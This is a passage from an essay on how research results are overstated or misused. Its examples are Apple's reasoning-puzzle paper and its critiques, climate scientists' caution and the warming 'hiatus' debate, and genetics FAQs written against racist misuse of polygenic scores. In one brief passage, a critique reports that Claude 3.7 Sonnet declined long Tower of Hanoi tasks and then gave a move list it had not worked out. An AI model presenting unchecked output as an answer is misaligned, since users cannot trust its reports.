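Readers took the broader claim much further. Zvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes a post with 12 million views announcing that Apple had "just proved" that these models don't reason at all and only memorise patterns. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating" and thought it now very unlikely that models like Claude would lead to human-level general AI. He acknowledged a weakness in the argument, that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that a machine worth calling generally intelligent should have a computer's reliability as well as human adaptability. That is a reasonable standard for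 such a machine, but a model that falls short of it may still be able to reason.

Zvi blamed the reaction more on the paper's abstract than on the media. The revised abstract reports a "complete accuracy collapse" but does not say that models only memorise. The title probably did more damage. Willison thought it attracted people who already considered language models over-hyped.

### What the critics found

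Some of the river puzzles had no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all get across under the rules, but Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and counted them as failures.

Critics also objected that the models did not have room to write out long solutions. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the researchers allowed. The limit makes puzzles with thirteen or more disks impossible to write out in full, but it cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,600 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves in.

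*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, offers a better explanation for the medium-sized puzzles. Its author repeated part of the experiment and found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that the task was too long to do by hand. It then gave the correct general method, followed by a wrong list of moves that it had not worked through. The model had mostly declined to do the task, but the original researchers had treated its shorter working as a sign of a basic limit.

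Small errors also add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish seven disks in 28% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks almost never. Its scores would fall steeply even though it was no worse at choosing each move. Shojaee and colleagues reported that one model, DeepSeek-R1, still failed when they removed the randomness from how it chose its words, so that randomness was not the main cause. But a model can make mistakes without it.

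Some of these critics did not want to defend language models. Goedecke (2025) wrote in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* that he disliked the paper, even though he doesn't believe they are on the path to superintelligence.

Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper to remove the towers of more than twelve disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They maintained that their main findings stood, because the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

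The paper largely met Bowman's rule. The researchers named the models, which were fairly recent, and they had not picked puzzles because a particular model failed them. The rule doesn't cover whether a task is possible or whether the model attempted it, and those were the main problems. The finding would have been much harder to use as proof that AI doesn't reason if the paper had stated it more exactly: "The models we tested could rarely write out all 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake."

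Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers were trying to counter hype. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* says they overclaimed, though no more than the average machine-learning conference submission. A commenter on Zvi's post explained that authors in the field routinely exaggerate the importance of their work and that specialists have learned to ignore this. Here the exaggerated result was negative, so the exaggeration understated what the models could do. This fits the explanation from professional incentives better than Bowman's own explanation.

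### A joke that became a rebuttal

People who wanted to dismiss the Apple paper could cite Lawsen (2025). *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve, and reported that several models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and admitted that he had run too few trials for a firm result.

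Lawsen had meant the paper as obvious satire. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he realised his mistake when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. By then 9to5Mac (2025) had presented the paper as a detailed rebuttal. Shin (2025) had discussed it with a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, and later published a correction. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still circulating it after Lawsen had explained that it was a joke.

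Some of the paper's calculations were wrong, but the river crossings were impossible. Marcus was right that nobody should rely on the paper as a whole, but his point did not answer the objection about the crossings, which others had made seriously.

### Where the models stand

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) in Madrid repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only river crossings that have a solution. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, which have few solutions. But it had little difficulty with three pairs in a boat for two, the puzzle Shojaee and colleagues based their revised argument on. The failure they reported on that puzzle was therefore specific to the models they had tested, and did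 not show a limit on reasoning models in general.

The Tower of Hanoi results were less favorable to the model. The group asked for a few moves at a time, so that no single answer would be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled with as few as four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress. Length was therefore only part of the problem, and Shojaee and colleagues had found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand.

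Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. In February 2026, METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that newer models can do much longer software tasks, though the estimate does not measure how many disks they could manage by hand. Anyone who cites the eight-disk failure as a limit of today's models without testing one repeats Linzen's mistake.

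## Climate scientists facing organised opponents

For more than thirty years, opponents of climate policy have searched climate scientists' words for quotations they could use. Some had industries to protect, and they had the money and patience to repeat a good one for decades. One of their favourites came from an interview in which a scientist complained that the media leaves little room for caveats.

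### Schneider's last sentence

In October 1989, *Discover* magazine published an interview with the climatologist Stephen Schneider. He said that scientists had to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

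Opponents quoted the sentence about scary scenarios as a confession. Schneider (1996) complained in the American Physical Society's newsletter that they almost always left out his last line and the phrase "double ethical bind". He was replying to Julian Simon, who argued that human welfare was improving and that environmentalists wrongly predicted decline. In a passage reproduced by the campaign site DeSmog, Simon said that some forecasts are "knowingly exaggerated or false" and then immediately introduced Schneider. His version of the quotation included a sentence Schneider never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about this error after the issue was printed. But the version he then called correct still lacked the ending, although Schneider had explained the context to him months earlier in a television debate.

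Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* objects to a less heavily cut version, which keeps the sentence about balancing effectiveness and honesty but stops just before "I hope that means being both". This cut makes Schneider seem to have no preference between them. Curry (2011), though a critic of mainstream climate science, reproduced the passage with its last line in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*.

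Schneider's defence came only three sentences after the words that people misused. A longer disclaimer would have been just as easy to cut, but wording those sentences differently might have helped. "We have to" can describe a pressure or recommend giving in to it, and readers don't find out which he meant until the end of the paragraph. According to Times Higher Education, he said he had meant this part as a tongue-in-cheek caricature, which is hard to convey in print. "Reporters push us to offer scary scenarios and leave out our doubts" would have been much less useful to his opponents, though it would not have stopped anyone from inventing a quotation.

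Schneider recommended two remedies. Scientists could find short metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, so that anyone who repeats the metaphor repeats the uncertainty too. They could also write longer articles and books where interested people can look up the caveats. The longer works would probably not have stopped Simon, who already knew what he wanted to quote.

### The side of least drama

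Opponents used the quotation to argue that climate scientists exaggerate, a charge that can be checked against later measurements. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists tend to do the opposite, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones.

Brysse and colleagues relied mainly on other researchers' comparisons of observations with reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

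| Projection | What happened | How the projection did |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 report: temperature and sea level | Both rose less than the central projection | Too high |
| 2001 report: sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | It rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| 2001 report: a range for temperature | It rose 0.33°C in the 16 years from 1990 | Observations in the upper part of the range |
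| 2007 report: gradual loss of Arctic summer sea ice | Ice in summer 2007 was below the worst case | Too low |

The panel's statements on hurricanes were close to what ten specialists concluded in 2010, but slightly more forceful. Its projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost contains more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists about how the panel had estimated sea level rise for its 2007 report. New observations showed that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models predicted. The panel added up the contributions it could calculate well, assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay about the same, and explained in a caveat what it had left out. This gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres for 2100. The panel could instead have published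 rough estimates from simpler methods, or called its figure a probable lower bound. Within a few years, individual scientists had published estimates as high as two metres.

Several of the panel's authors said this was the best judgment they could make at the time, and they may be right. But the range would have been less misleading if they had called it a probable lower bound. A planner copying the range into a flood plan would have been much more likely to include those words than an explanation of ice flow.

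In the other case, NASA researchers did sound an alarm in February 1992, after finding high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical above the Arctic. They warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic hole did form.

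Brysse and colleagues accept that such attacks make some scientists more cautious, but they think scientists' own values matter more. Scientists admire restraint, and their usual statistical tests set a stricter limit on false alarms than on missed effects. Geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry was pressing them to reject it.

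### Objections to the pattern

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, writing as Gavin (2019) in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called these examples "weak tea". He thinks they mostly show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. He also thinks the failed ozone forecast shows why scientists should state the conditions on which a prediction depends. The *Washington Times* would have found it harder in May to mock a forecast that said "An Arctic ozone hole could open this spring if the cold lasts".

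Schmidt points out that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. Some forecast that Arctic sea ice was about to disappear, and others, in 2008, that the world was about to cool. He had criticised the sea-ice forecasts himself, for lacking a physical basis rather than for being dramatic. He adds that the theory is hard to disprove, since nobody expects a reticent scientist to admit to being one. A commenter called stefan replied that these scientists were exceptions. He said that colleagues ridicule people who make bold claims, and that a large group writing by consensus tends to settle on what everyone can accept.

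The comparisons are also few, and two of the main studies examined many of the same years. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only a small share of all climate projections. Surface temperature soon became a counterexample, since in the years after 2000 it rose considerably more slowly than climate models had projected on average. The evidence for least drama is therefore better for ice and sea level than for temperature.

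### Opponents' words in scientists' papers

The slower warming led to another argument about opponents' effect on the science. In 2015 the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and three others proposed that opponents' ideas were "seeping" into scientists' own work. Lewandowsky gives two conditions for seepage in *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*. Scientists must have adopted language or assumptions from outside their field, or from a few dissenters within it, and in doing so must have departed from their earlier practice without a good reason.

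He suggests three ways it could happen. Scientists whom opponents call alarmists may play down a danger to avoid fitting the label. If a minority view is widely publicised, scientists who disagree with it may wrongly think they are the minority and keep quiet. And people tend to think propaganda works on others but not on themselves, so a scientist who spends years refuting a claim may not notice he has started to use its vocabulary.

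Lewandowsky's main example is the "pause" or "hiatus" in global warming. Opponents had been talking about a pause for about a decade. Journalists picked up the idea, and then climate scientists began using the words in their papers. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf says that the IPCC adopted "hiatus" even though the German government warned that it was misleading. Some papers opened by treating level temperatures "despite" rising greenhouse gases as a puzzle, although scientists had long known that natural variation could hide the warming for a decade or so.

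Lewandowsky also noticed that scientists paid more attention to slow warming than to fast warming. In the 15 years up to 2007 the world warmed faster than usual, but no journal devoted a special issue to explaining "catastrophic" warming. When it then warmed more slowly than usual, several journals published special issues on the slowdown. He agrees that this research taught scientists a good deal about natural variation, and he does not say it was wrong. But he objects that by calling the slowdown a pause, they helped convince the public that warming had stopped.

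Richard Betts of the UK Met Office disagreed. He said climate scientists had studied short-term variation long before anyone talked about a pause. Fast warming after 1992 had not surprised them, because the planet was recovering from temporary cooling caused by the eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Lewandowsky answered that he had meant the whole period from 1992 to 2007, which the volcano does not fully explain. But he conceded that their dispute seemed to be mainly about "semantics and the imputation of scientists' motives".

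### How the hiatus appears and vanishes

An invented temperature record shows how much the start date can matter. Suppose the world warms by exactly 0.02°C a year, except that one year is 0.2°C hotter than that trend. A strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, could do this. A straight line fitted to the ten years beginning with the hot year rises by only 0.09°C per decade, while one fitted to the ten years beginning a year later rises by 0.20°C, even though the underlying warming is the same.

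E&E News' *Mainstream scientists say a warming ‘slowdown’ occurred* reports that sceptics used the gap between models and observations to suggest that global warming had stopped in 1998, a hot year in the temperature record.

The result also depends on which earlier period a researcher uses for comparison. Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016), in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, looked at several:

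| Recent warming compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| The last 30 and the last 50 years up to 2014 | The latest 15 years warmed more slowly in all three temperature records |
| 1950 to 1999 | No slowdown, according to a 2015 study by Thomas Karl and colleagues |
| 1972 to 2001 | Warming from 2001 to 2014 was significantly slower |

From the 1950s to the 1970s, sulphate pollution roughly cancelled the warming from greenhouse gases. Including those decades lowers the average warming rate, which makes the rate in recent years look normal. Fyfe and colleagues prefer to start in 1972 because human influence on the climate grew fairly steadily after that, and because a slow cycle in the Pacific stayed in its warm phase until about 2001.

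Their choice of periods to compare also affects the answer. They think natural variation added to the warming before 2001 and reduced it afterwards, so part of the slowdown they found comes from comparing an unusually fast period with an unusually slow one. This doesn't matter to someone asking whether the surface warmed more slowly than before, because it did. But it could easily mislead someone asking whether greenhouse gases had begun to warm the planet less.

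### The case for studying the slowdown

Fyfe and colleagues replied to Karl's group and to a later paper in which Lewandowsky and others found no evidence that the period was "unique or particularly unusual". Fyfe's ten co-authors included Michael Mann and Benjamin Santer, both frequent targets of climate sceptics. *Leading Scientists Say Warming Slowdown Was Real* (Upton, 2016) quotes Mann as saying that scientists "shouldn't sweep the early 2000s warming slowdown under the rug".

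They argued that the gap between models and observations needed explaining, whatever it was called. Ten of 262 simulations happened to have the Pacific in the same cool phase as the real ocean, and those ten reproduced the slower warming. The research also showed that the models had used the wrong figures for recent volcanic eruptions, and it improved estimates of how much heat the oceans absorb. If scientists had avoided the subject because their opponents had raised it, they might have learned much of this later or not at all.

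Ed Hawkins, another co-author, defended the work in Climate Lab Book's *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*. He said scientists would have needed to do all the same research if warming had sped up to 0.3°C per decade when the models projected 0.5°C. This is a good answer to the charge of unequal treatment, because it means scientists were responding to the size of the gap between models and observations, not to the good news of a slowdown. A commenter remembered the history differently. He said the argument on the sceptics' blogs began with rising carbon dioxide and flat temperatures, and often nobody mentioned the models. Even if he is right, a question first asked by opponents may still be worth answering.

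The two sides agreed more than their papers suggest. Fyfe and colleagues accepted that "paused" and "hiatus" were unfortunate words and offered "temporary slowdown" instead. They also thanked Karl, Lewandowsky and Oreskes for comments on earlier drafts. Hawkins later said that Karl and Lewandowsky had agreed on record with what the paper said.

*Global surface warming continues without pause contrary to denier claims* (Sou, 2016) reports that the blogger Anthony Watts promoted a paper by Fyfe and colleagues, although he usually scoffed at most of them. He cited a newspaper article which said that the paper contradicted a study from the year before, which was accurate but incomplete. Fyfe and colleagues had made the paper easier for him to use by writing "slowdown or hiatus" in their first sentence and not saying until a few paragraphs later that warming had not stopped. They could have begun,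 "Surface warming slowed after 2001 but did not stop." That would have made the paper less useful to Watts without any loss to climate scientists.

### Why scientists were cautious

Readers can't tell from a low estimate alone whether the scientists behind it feared an attack, disliked drama or lacked the data for a higher one. The scientists who produced the 2007 sea level range pointed to the state of the data, while Brysse and colleagues saw a preference for the less alarming option. Both explanations could be true. Schmidt also discusses the possibility that scientists soften bad news because they think frightened people give up, though he sees little evidence for it.

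Interviews reveal more about scientists' caution than published papers do. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the panel published. If so, the panel was making the mistake Bowman warned of in AI research, underclaiming. Coastal planners who relied on its figures would then have prepared too little. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the panel's reports, thought his colleagues had grown more careful after industry groups vilified Santer over the 1995 report, which attributed global warming to human activity. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University told Lewandowsky's group that he "can't help but think" the attacks make him water down what he says.

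These accounts show that some scientists feel the pressure, but not how far it has moved any estimate. The 1995 report had already projected too little sea level rise before anyone attacked Santer over it, so those attacks cannot explain the whole pattern. Brysse and colleagues also argue that American politics cannot be the cause, because the panel's authors come from all over the world. This argument is less convincing, because a few nervous authors could make a jointly written report more cautious.

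Researchers could test the explanations better by asking authors for their private estimates before drafting and comparing these with what the group publishes. If fear is an important cause, the gap should be widest on subjects that opponents attack. If scientists just dislike drama, the gap should be about as wide on equally alarming subjects that opponents ignore.

### The Energy Department's report

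On 29 July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a 141-page report that played down the dangers of climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, including John Christy and Judith Curry, who had quoted Schneider in full. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the report to support its plan to revoke the 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare. The finding gives the agency its authority to regulate those gases.

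Within days, scientists cited in the report began to object. At least ten told NOTUS, in *‘A Serious Misuse of My Research’*, that it misrepresented their work. One, an astrobiologist, said his group's work had "no relevance" to the subject. Santer told the news agency AFP that the report "completely misrepresents my work" (*US Energy Department misrepresents climate science in new report*, 2025). In *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*, Hausfather (2025) objected to the report and to the EPA's proposal, which cited him to argue that the 2009 finding had been too pessimistic.

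An author's complaint does not prove misuse, because authors sometimes dislike conclusions that their work does support, so it helps to look at particular claims. FOX 29's *Dozens of scientists cite errors in Energy Department climate change report* describes a dispute about drought. The Energy Department report found no evidence of intense "meteorological" drought, which means a shortage of rain. Critics replied that hotter air also dries out the soil through evaporation, and that published studies show climate change has made droughts worse in this way. A specialist would notice that "meteorological" narrows the claim, but most readers probably wouldn't, and the caveat would mislead them into thinking that climate change has not made drought worse.

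The report was partly right to criticise researchers for relying too much on RCP8.5, a scenario in which emissions keep climbing for decades, and for presenting it as business as usual. According to Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025), the scientists who wrote a long rebuttal accepted this criticism where researchers had used the scenario as a simple prediction of future emissions, but denied that the IPCC had misused it. Researchers who called an increasingly implausible scenario "business as usual" gave their opponents a legitimate complaint that a more accurate label would have prevented.

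According to Mother Jones (2025), Wright denied steering the report's conclusions. A department spokesperson quoted by The Journal said that government researchers had reviewed the report internally and that the public would have 30 days to comment. But Waldman (2026) found in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* that scientists inside the department had called it "misleading" and "unjustified". Their emails became public through a lawsuit public interest groups brought against the department.

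More caveats in the cited papers would probably not have prevented this, because the researchers who wrote the report knew how to read a climate paper. Bloomberg Government's *Scientists Assail Energy Department Climate Report as Flawed* (2025) reports that more than 85 scientists, led by Dessler, produced a correction of over 450 pages, about three times the length of the original.

Dessler and his colleagues had an advantage that most misquoted authors lack. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Axios that the EPA would have to respond to their critique in detail in its final decision, and that judges would see the critique if the decision went to court. In such cases, a clearly stated limit in an old paper can help even if the people who misused the paper ignored it, because their critics can show it to a judge. RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026)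 reported in an update on 30 January 2026 that the judge had ruled against the Energy Department.

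## Geneticists who publish explanations beside their papers

The Social Science Genetic Association Consortium tries to answer misuse in advance, whereas Dessler and his colleagues wrote their correction after the Energy Department had misused climate research. The consortium, an international group, looks for links between people's DNA and outcomes such as how long they stay in school, and it usually publishes a long set of questions and answers with each major paper. The practice began with its first project, in 2013, for which Benjamin, Carmichael and colleagues prepared *FAQs about “GWAS of 126,559 individuals”*.

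The consortium had good reason to expect misuse. In the twentieth century, claims that heredity explained social inequality helped lead to forced sterilisation, bans on interracial marriage and genocide, and racist groups still cite genetics.

### How a genome-wide study produces a score

In a genome-wide association study, researchers look at millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs. Everyone has two copies of nearly all these places, one from each parent. The researchers test whether an outcome, such as height or years of schooling, is higher or lower on average among people with more copies of a variant.

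A variant can be linked to an outcome without causing it. Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with chopsticks in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, which accompanies the consortium's 2022 study of education. Some variants are more common among people of Asian ancestry, who are also more likely, for cultural reasons, to use chopsticks, so a careless study would find variants "for" using chopsticks. Even a variant that has an effect may work through people's surroundings. One group of variants is linked to lung cancer, probably because it affects how people smoke, so the link might largely disappear in a country without tobacco.

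Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied about three million people for *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*. They found 3,952 variants linked to years of education, and the median variant went with only 1.4 extra weeks of schooling per copy. Since no single variant predicts much, researchers add up a great many of them in a polygenic score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

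Here x is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and w is the weight the study gives that variant. In an invented example with three variants, the weights are 1.4, 0.8 and −0.6 weeks. Someone with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third has a score of 2.2 weeks. The real score uses about a million variants.

Among people of European ancestry, the score predicted about 13% of the variation in years of education. Using it to guess whether someone was in the more educated half of the population would give the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The results look much more impressive at the extremes. In one American sample, 7% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had graduated from college, compared with 71% in the highest tenth. But people with the same fairly low score had anywhere from about 7 to 22 years of schooling.

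### Why the score cannot compare groups

Once everyone has a score, anyone can easily average the scores for each ethnic group and compare that average with the group's average schooling. The result would look like a measurement of inborn ability, which is what racists want.

The comparison doesn't work, partly because the researchers studied only people of European ancestry to avoid the chopstick problem, so the weights fit that population. Many of the variants have no effect themselves but mark a nearby stretch of DNA that does, and how reliably they mark it differs between populations. Some variants are also more common in one population by chance, and the same variant may matter more or less in a different school system.

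Benjamin and colleagues give the example of height, which is easy to measure. In an earlier study, scores for height predicted that Europeans would be tallest, then South Asians, then Africans. In fact, the African populations were about as tall as the European ones, and both tended to be taller than the South Asian populations.

The education score also works badly within other groups. In two American samples, it predicted 12.0% and 15.8% of the variation among people of European ancestry, but only 1.3% and 2.3% among people of African ancestry. The researchers calculated that genetic differences between the populations alone would have left the score with about 35% of its predictive power. It kept only 10 to 15%, so they think environmental differences probably matter too, though they call this analysis "only suggestive".

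Someone who wanted to blame discrimination for the gap in schooling between the groups could also misuse that result. It concerns how well the score works within each group and doesn't explain why one group gets more schooling than another.

### A forty-page companion

Okbay and colleagues' paper is 13 journal pages long. The document explaining it is 40 pages long, including six of references, and answers 25 questions. Most of the questions cover the methods and results, and the last seven cover what people might wrongly conclude or do.

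| Possible misreading | Answer from Benjamin and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The researchers found "the gene for" education | They found many variants, each with a very weak link |
| They found "the genes for" education | Social and other environmental factors account for most of the variation, and the same variants are linked to many other things |
| A person's education is fixed at conception | Glasses would help people see even if genes caused all the differences in eyesight |
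| The score can predict how far a particular person will go in school | It misses 87% of the variation |
| The score works equally well for everyone | It predicts far less outside European populations and cannot compare them with others |
| Schools should use the score to make decisions | For one person, it is only slightly better than a coin flip |

Benjamin and colleagues answer four of these questions with "No" or "No and no" before giving reasons, so a journalist who reads only the first word still gets the disclaimer. A teacher or doctor who wants to know more can read the reasons. METR's table of unsupported conclusions also combines short disclaimers with reasons, but the geneticists have room to explain each answer with an example.

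They also prefer "polygenic index" to "polygenic score", because "score" can sound like a judgment of someone's worth. The change has little downside, although anyone who reads other researchers' papers has to learn that the two terms mean the same thing. The habit of writing "score" is hard to break, and Benjamin and colleagues themselves slip back into it at least twice.

The last question is whether the research could lead to discrimination. They admit that people could misunderstand or misuse the results, but argue that giving up the research would have downsides too. Earlier studies with far too few participants had reported genetic effects ten to a hundred times larger than the real ones, and the consortium's work helped to correct them. Its studies also found no support for the idea that genes on the X chromosome explain why men's and women's cognitive performance varies by different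 amounts. Without the research, nobody could cite that result against someone who argues that girls are born less suited to education.

A companion document doesn't protect the paper's own sentences from misuse. The consortium's previous study, *Gene discovery and polygenic prediction from a genome-wide association study* (2018), covered 1.1 million people. In its abstract, Lee, Wedow and colleagues wrote that their scores "explain 11-13% of the variance in educational attainment". "Explain" is a technical term here and does not mean "cause", and the sentence doesn't mention ancestry. They could have written, "Among people of European ancestry, the scores predict 11–13% of the variation in years of education." Anyone who wanted to use that sentence to compare ethnic groups would have had to cut the reference to European ancestry.

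### Who uses the explanations

Some honest readers seem to use these documents. Add Health (2018), a long-running survey of young Americans that offers polygenic scores to researchers, referred its readers to the consortium's document to learn "what the results mean". People who download the scores are probably the most important readers to reach, because they will write the next papers.

The evidence about journalists is weaker. The consortium (SSGAC) lists press coverage of its work on its website and credits The Atlantic with "appropriate interpretations" of the 2018 study. But this is the consortium's own judgment, and a careful reporter could have reached the same interpretations by reading the paper or calling the researchers. The list also includes an article published the same day in the German newspaper Welt, with a headline that translates as "How genes influence intelligence".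 Lee and colleagues had also studied cognitive performance, so the headline had some basis, but it replaced the study's main subject, years of education, with a more provocative one.

To test the explanatory document fairly, researchers could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of journalists, then have people who don't know which journalists received it compare the articles for errors. Counting good articles published after the document came out cannot separate its effect from the reporters' skill.

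Companies that offer genetic predictions are a harder audience because they are unlikely to publicise the consortium's document, though a regulator could quote it. Some online services have used the consortium's results to predict customers' own prospects, and Benjamin and colleagues say customers should regard such predictions "essentially as entertainment". Other companies sell genetic tests for choosing embryos. In a 2021 article on the consortium's press list, researchers warned that companies overstate what these tests can do.

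### The Buffalo attack

In May 2022, less than two months after Okbay and colleagues published their study, a white supremacist killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had posted a 180-page text that cited research on behavioural genetics. *Terrorist Cites Genetic Research to Promote White Supremacy*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, quotes the scientist Kevin Bird as saying that the text referred to genome-wide studies of IQ and education.

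According to Scientific American (2022), there was no reason to believe that the attacker had understood the papers, or even read them, and he had more likely collected them from message boards and social media. If so, he would not have seen a companion document or a caveat on page nine. By then the consortium had been publishing explanations for nine years, and these had not kept this kind of research out of extremist propaganda. One case cannot show whether the explanations had deterred anyone less committed, such as a teenager who looks up a paper cited on a message board.

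Scientists responded by criticising the attacker's interpretations, as geneticist Jedidiah Carlson (2022) describes in *Spread This Like Wildfire!*. The consortium's document could help with such rebuttals, because it already contains the height example and the reasons scores cannot be used to compare groups, though it would mainly help the people who read the rebuttals.

Scientists had faced a similar demand in the 1970s. According to Freethought Blogs' *How can you research the science of race* (2022), the National Front, a British far-right party, cited the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen in its propaganda to argue that races differ innately in intelligence. In 1978 the biologist Steven Rose called on them in *Nature* to dissociate themselves from the party "publicly and unequivocally", and both did.

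They were both leading supporters of the theory that genes could explain differences in IQ between racial groups, so they could reject the National Front more easily than its claim. The party had overstated their certainty but had not invented their position. The consortium can reject the claim too, because its own results give reasons why the comparison fails.

### Who shares genetics papers

Two years before the attack, Carlson and Harris (2020) tried to measure how much attention biology gets from extremists. For *Quantifying and contextualizing the impact of bioRxiv preprints*, they collected 331,696 tweets about 1,800 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They chose preprints that had attracted a lot of attention on Twitter.

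To work out who was sharing each preprint, the researchers looked at how each user's followers described themselves in their profiles. If many followers called themselves professors or students of genetics, the user was probably an academic. By this method, academics made up most of the audience for about 96% of the preprints.

They used a different method to look for extremists, measuring how much each user's followers overlapped with those of 20 prominent white nationalist accounts. The median overlap was 0.1%, and they counted a user as connected to the white nationalist network if that user's overlap was more than 2%. For 182 of the 1,800 preprints, more than 5% of the users who shared the paper were connected. For 14, more than 30% were. Most of the preprints with the highest percentages of connected users were about genetics, evolution, neuroscience or animal behaviour.

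| Median for each group | The 182 preprints | The other 1,618 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 136 | 110 |
| Mentions in mainstream news | 4 | 1 |
| Academic share of the audience | 76% | 94% |
| Citations by other researchers | 3 | 3 |

Carlson and Harris point out that someone who shares many followers with white nationalists doesn't necessarily share their views, since that person might spend a lot of time arguing with them. Carlson and Harris also didn't analyse what the tweets said, so their figures show who was interested in a paper but not how many people misused it.

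The measurements are still useful to authors, who otherwise have to guess who will read their papers. Carlson and Harris set up a website where anyone can look up the audience for each of the preprints, and they suggest that scientists who find an unwelcome audience could change how they present the work. A geneticist could then write explanations only for papers that extremists were sharing.

In 2023, the *Nature* letter "Reviewers: intercept weaponization of genetics" proposed that peer reviewers help prevent misuse. A reviewer who doesn't share the author's assumptions may well notice a sentence that would invite it. However, reviewers see a paper after its preprint is already public. When Carlson and Harris compared eight preprints with their later journal versions, the journal versions drew relatively less attention from users connected to white nationalists. They warn that this small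 sample was extremely biased, so it can't show that peer review made the difference.

### A journal makes it a requirement

On 18 August 2022, *Nature Human Behaviour* announced that its editors would consider whether a paper could harm groups of people who had not taken part in the research. Its publisher, Springer Nature, set out the details in *Editorial principles and guidance*.

Under the guidance, researchers who study groups defined by race, sex, religion and similar attributes should put their findings in context to minimise "potential misuse". If someone could use a study to undermine people's rights because of their sex or sexual orientation, the authors must discuss that risk in the article. Editors may ask for changes and, in severe cases, refuse or retract a paper. In research on sex and gender, they may also add disclaimers. The consortium's geneticists had chosen to write defensively,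 but under these rules an editor could require it.

The most disputed rule covers content that undermines the rights and dignity of a group, or "could reasonably be perceived" to do so. Editors can therefore act on how people might read a paper, even if everything in it is correct. The word "reasonably" should rule out extremists' interpretations, but editors still have to decide which other interpretations are reasonable.

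The journal's guidance drew fierce criticism. Pinker, who thinks responsible writers should anticipate misreadings, called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed", according to City Journal's *And Yet It Moves*. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech organisation FIRE, called its statement "an epistemic catastrophe". Bo Winegard, a social psychologist writing in Quillette (2022), accepted that ethics should limit what researchers do to their participants, but objected to extending the same rules to indirect harm. He also found the guidance vague, as did FIRE in its own critique. The journalist Jesse Singal (2022) argued in *It Is Bad To Alter Or Retract Published Research* that editors should not change or withdraw papers that contain no factual errors.

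The Conversation's *New ethics guidance for top science journals* raised a more practical worry, that interest groups could use the guidance to demand retractions. Such groups would want to suppress a finding rather than quote it. They could complain about the consortium's results on the X chromosome as easily as about its results on ancestry.

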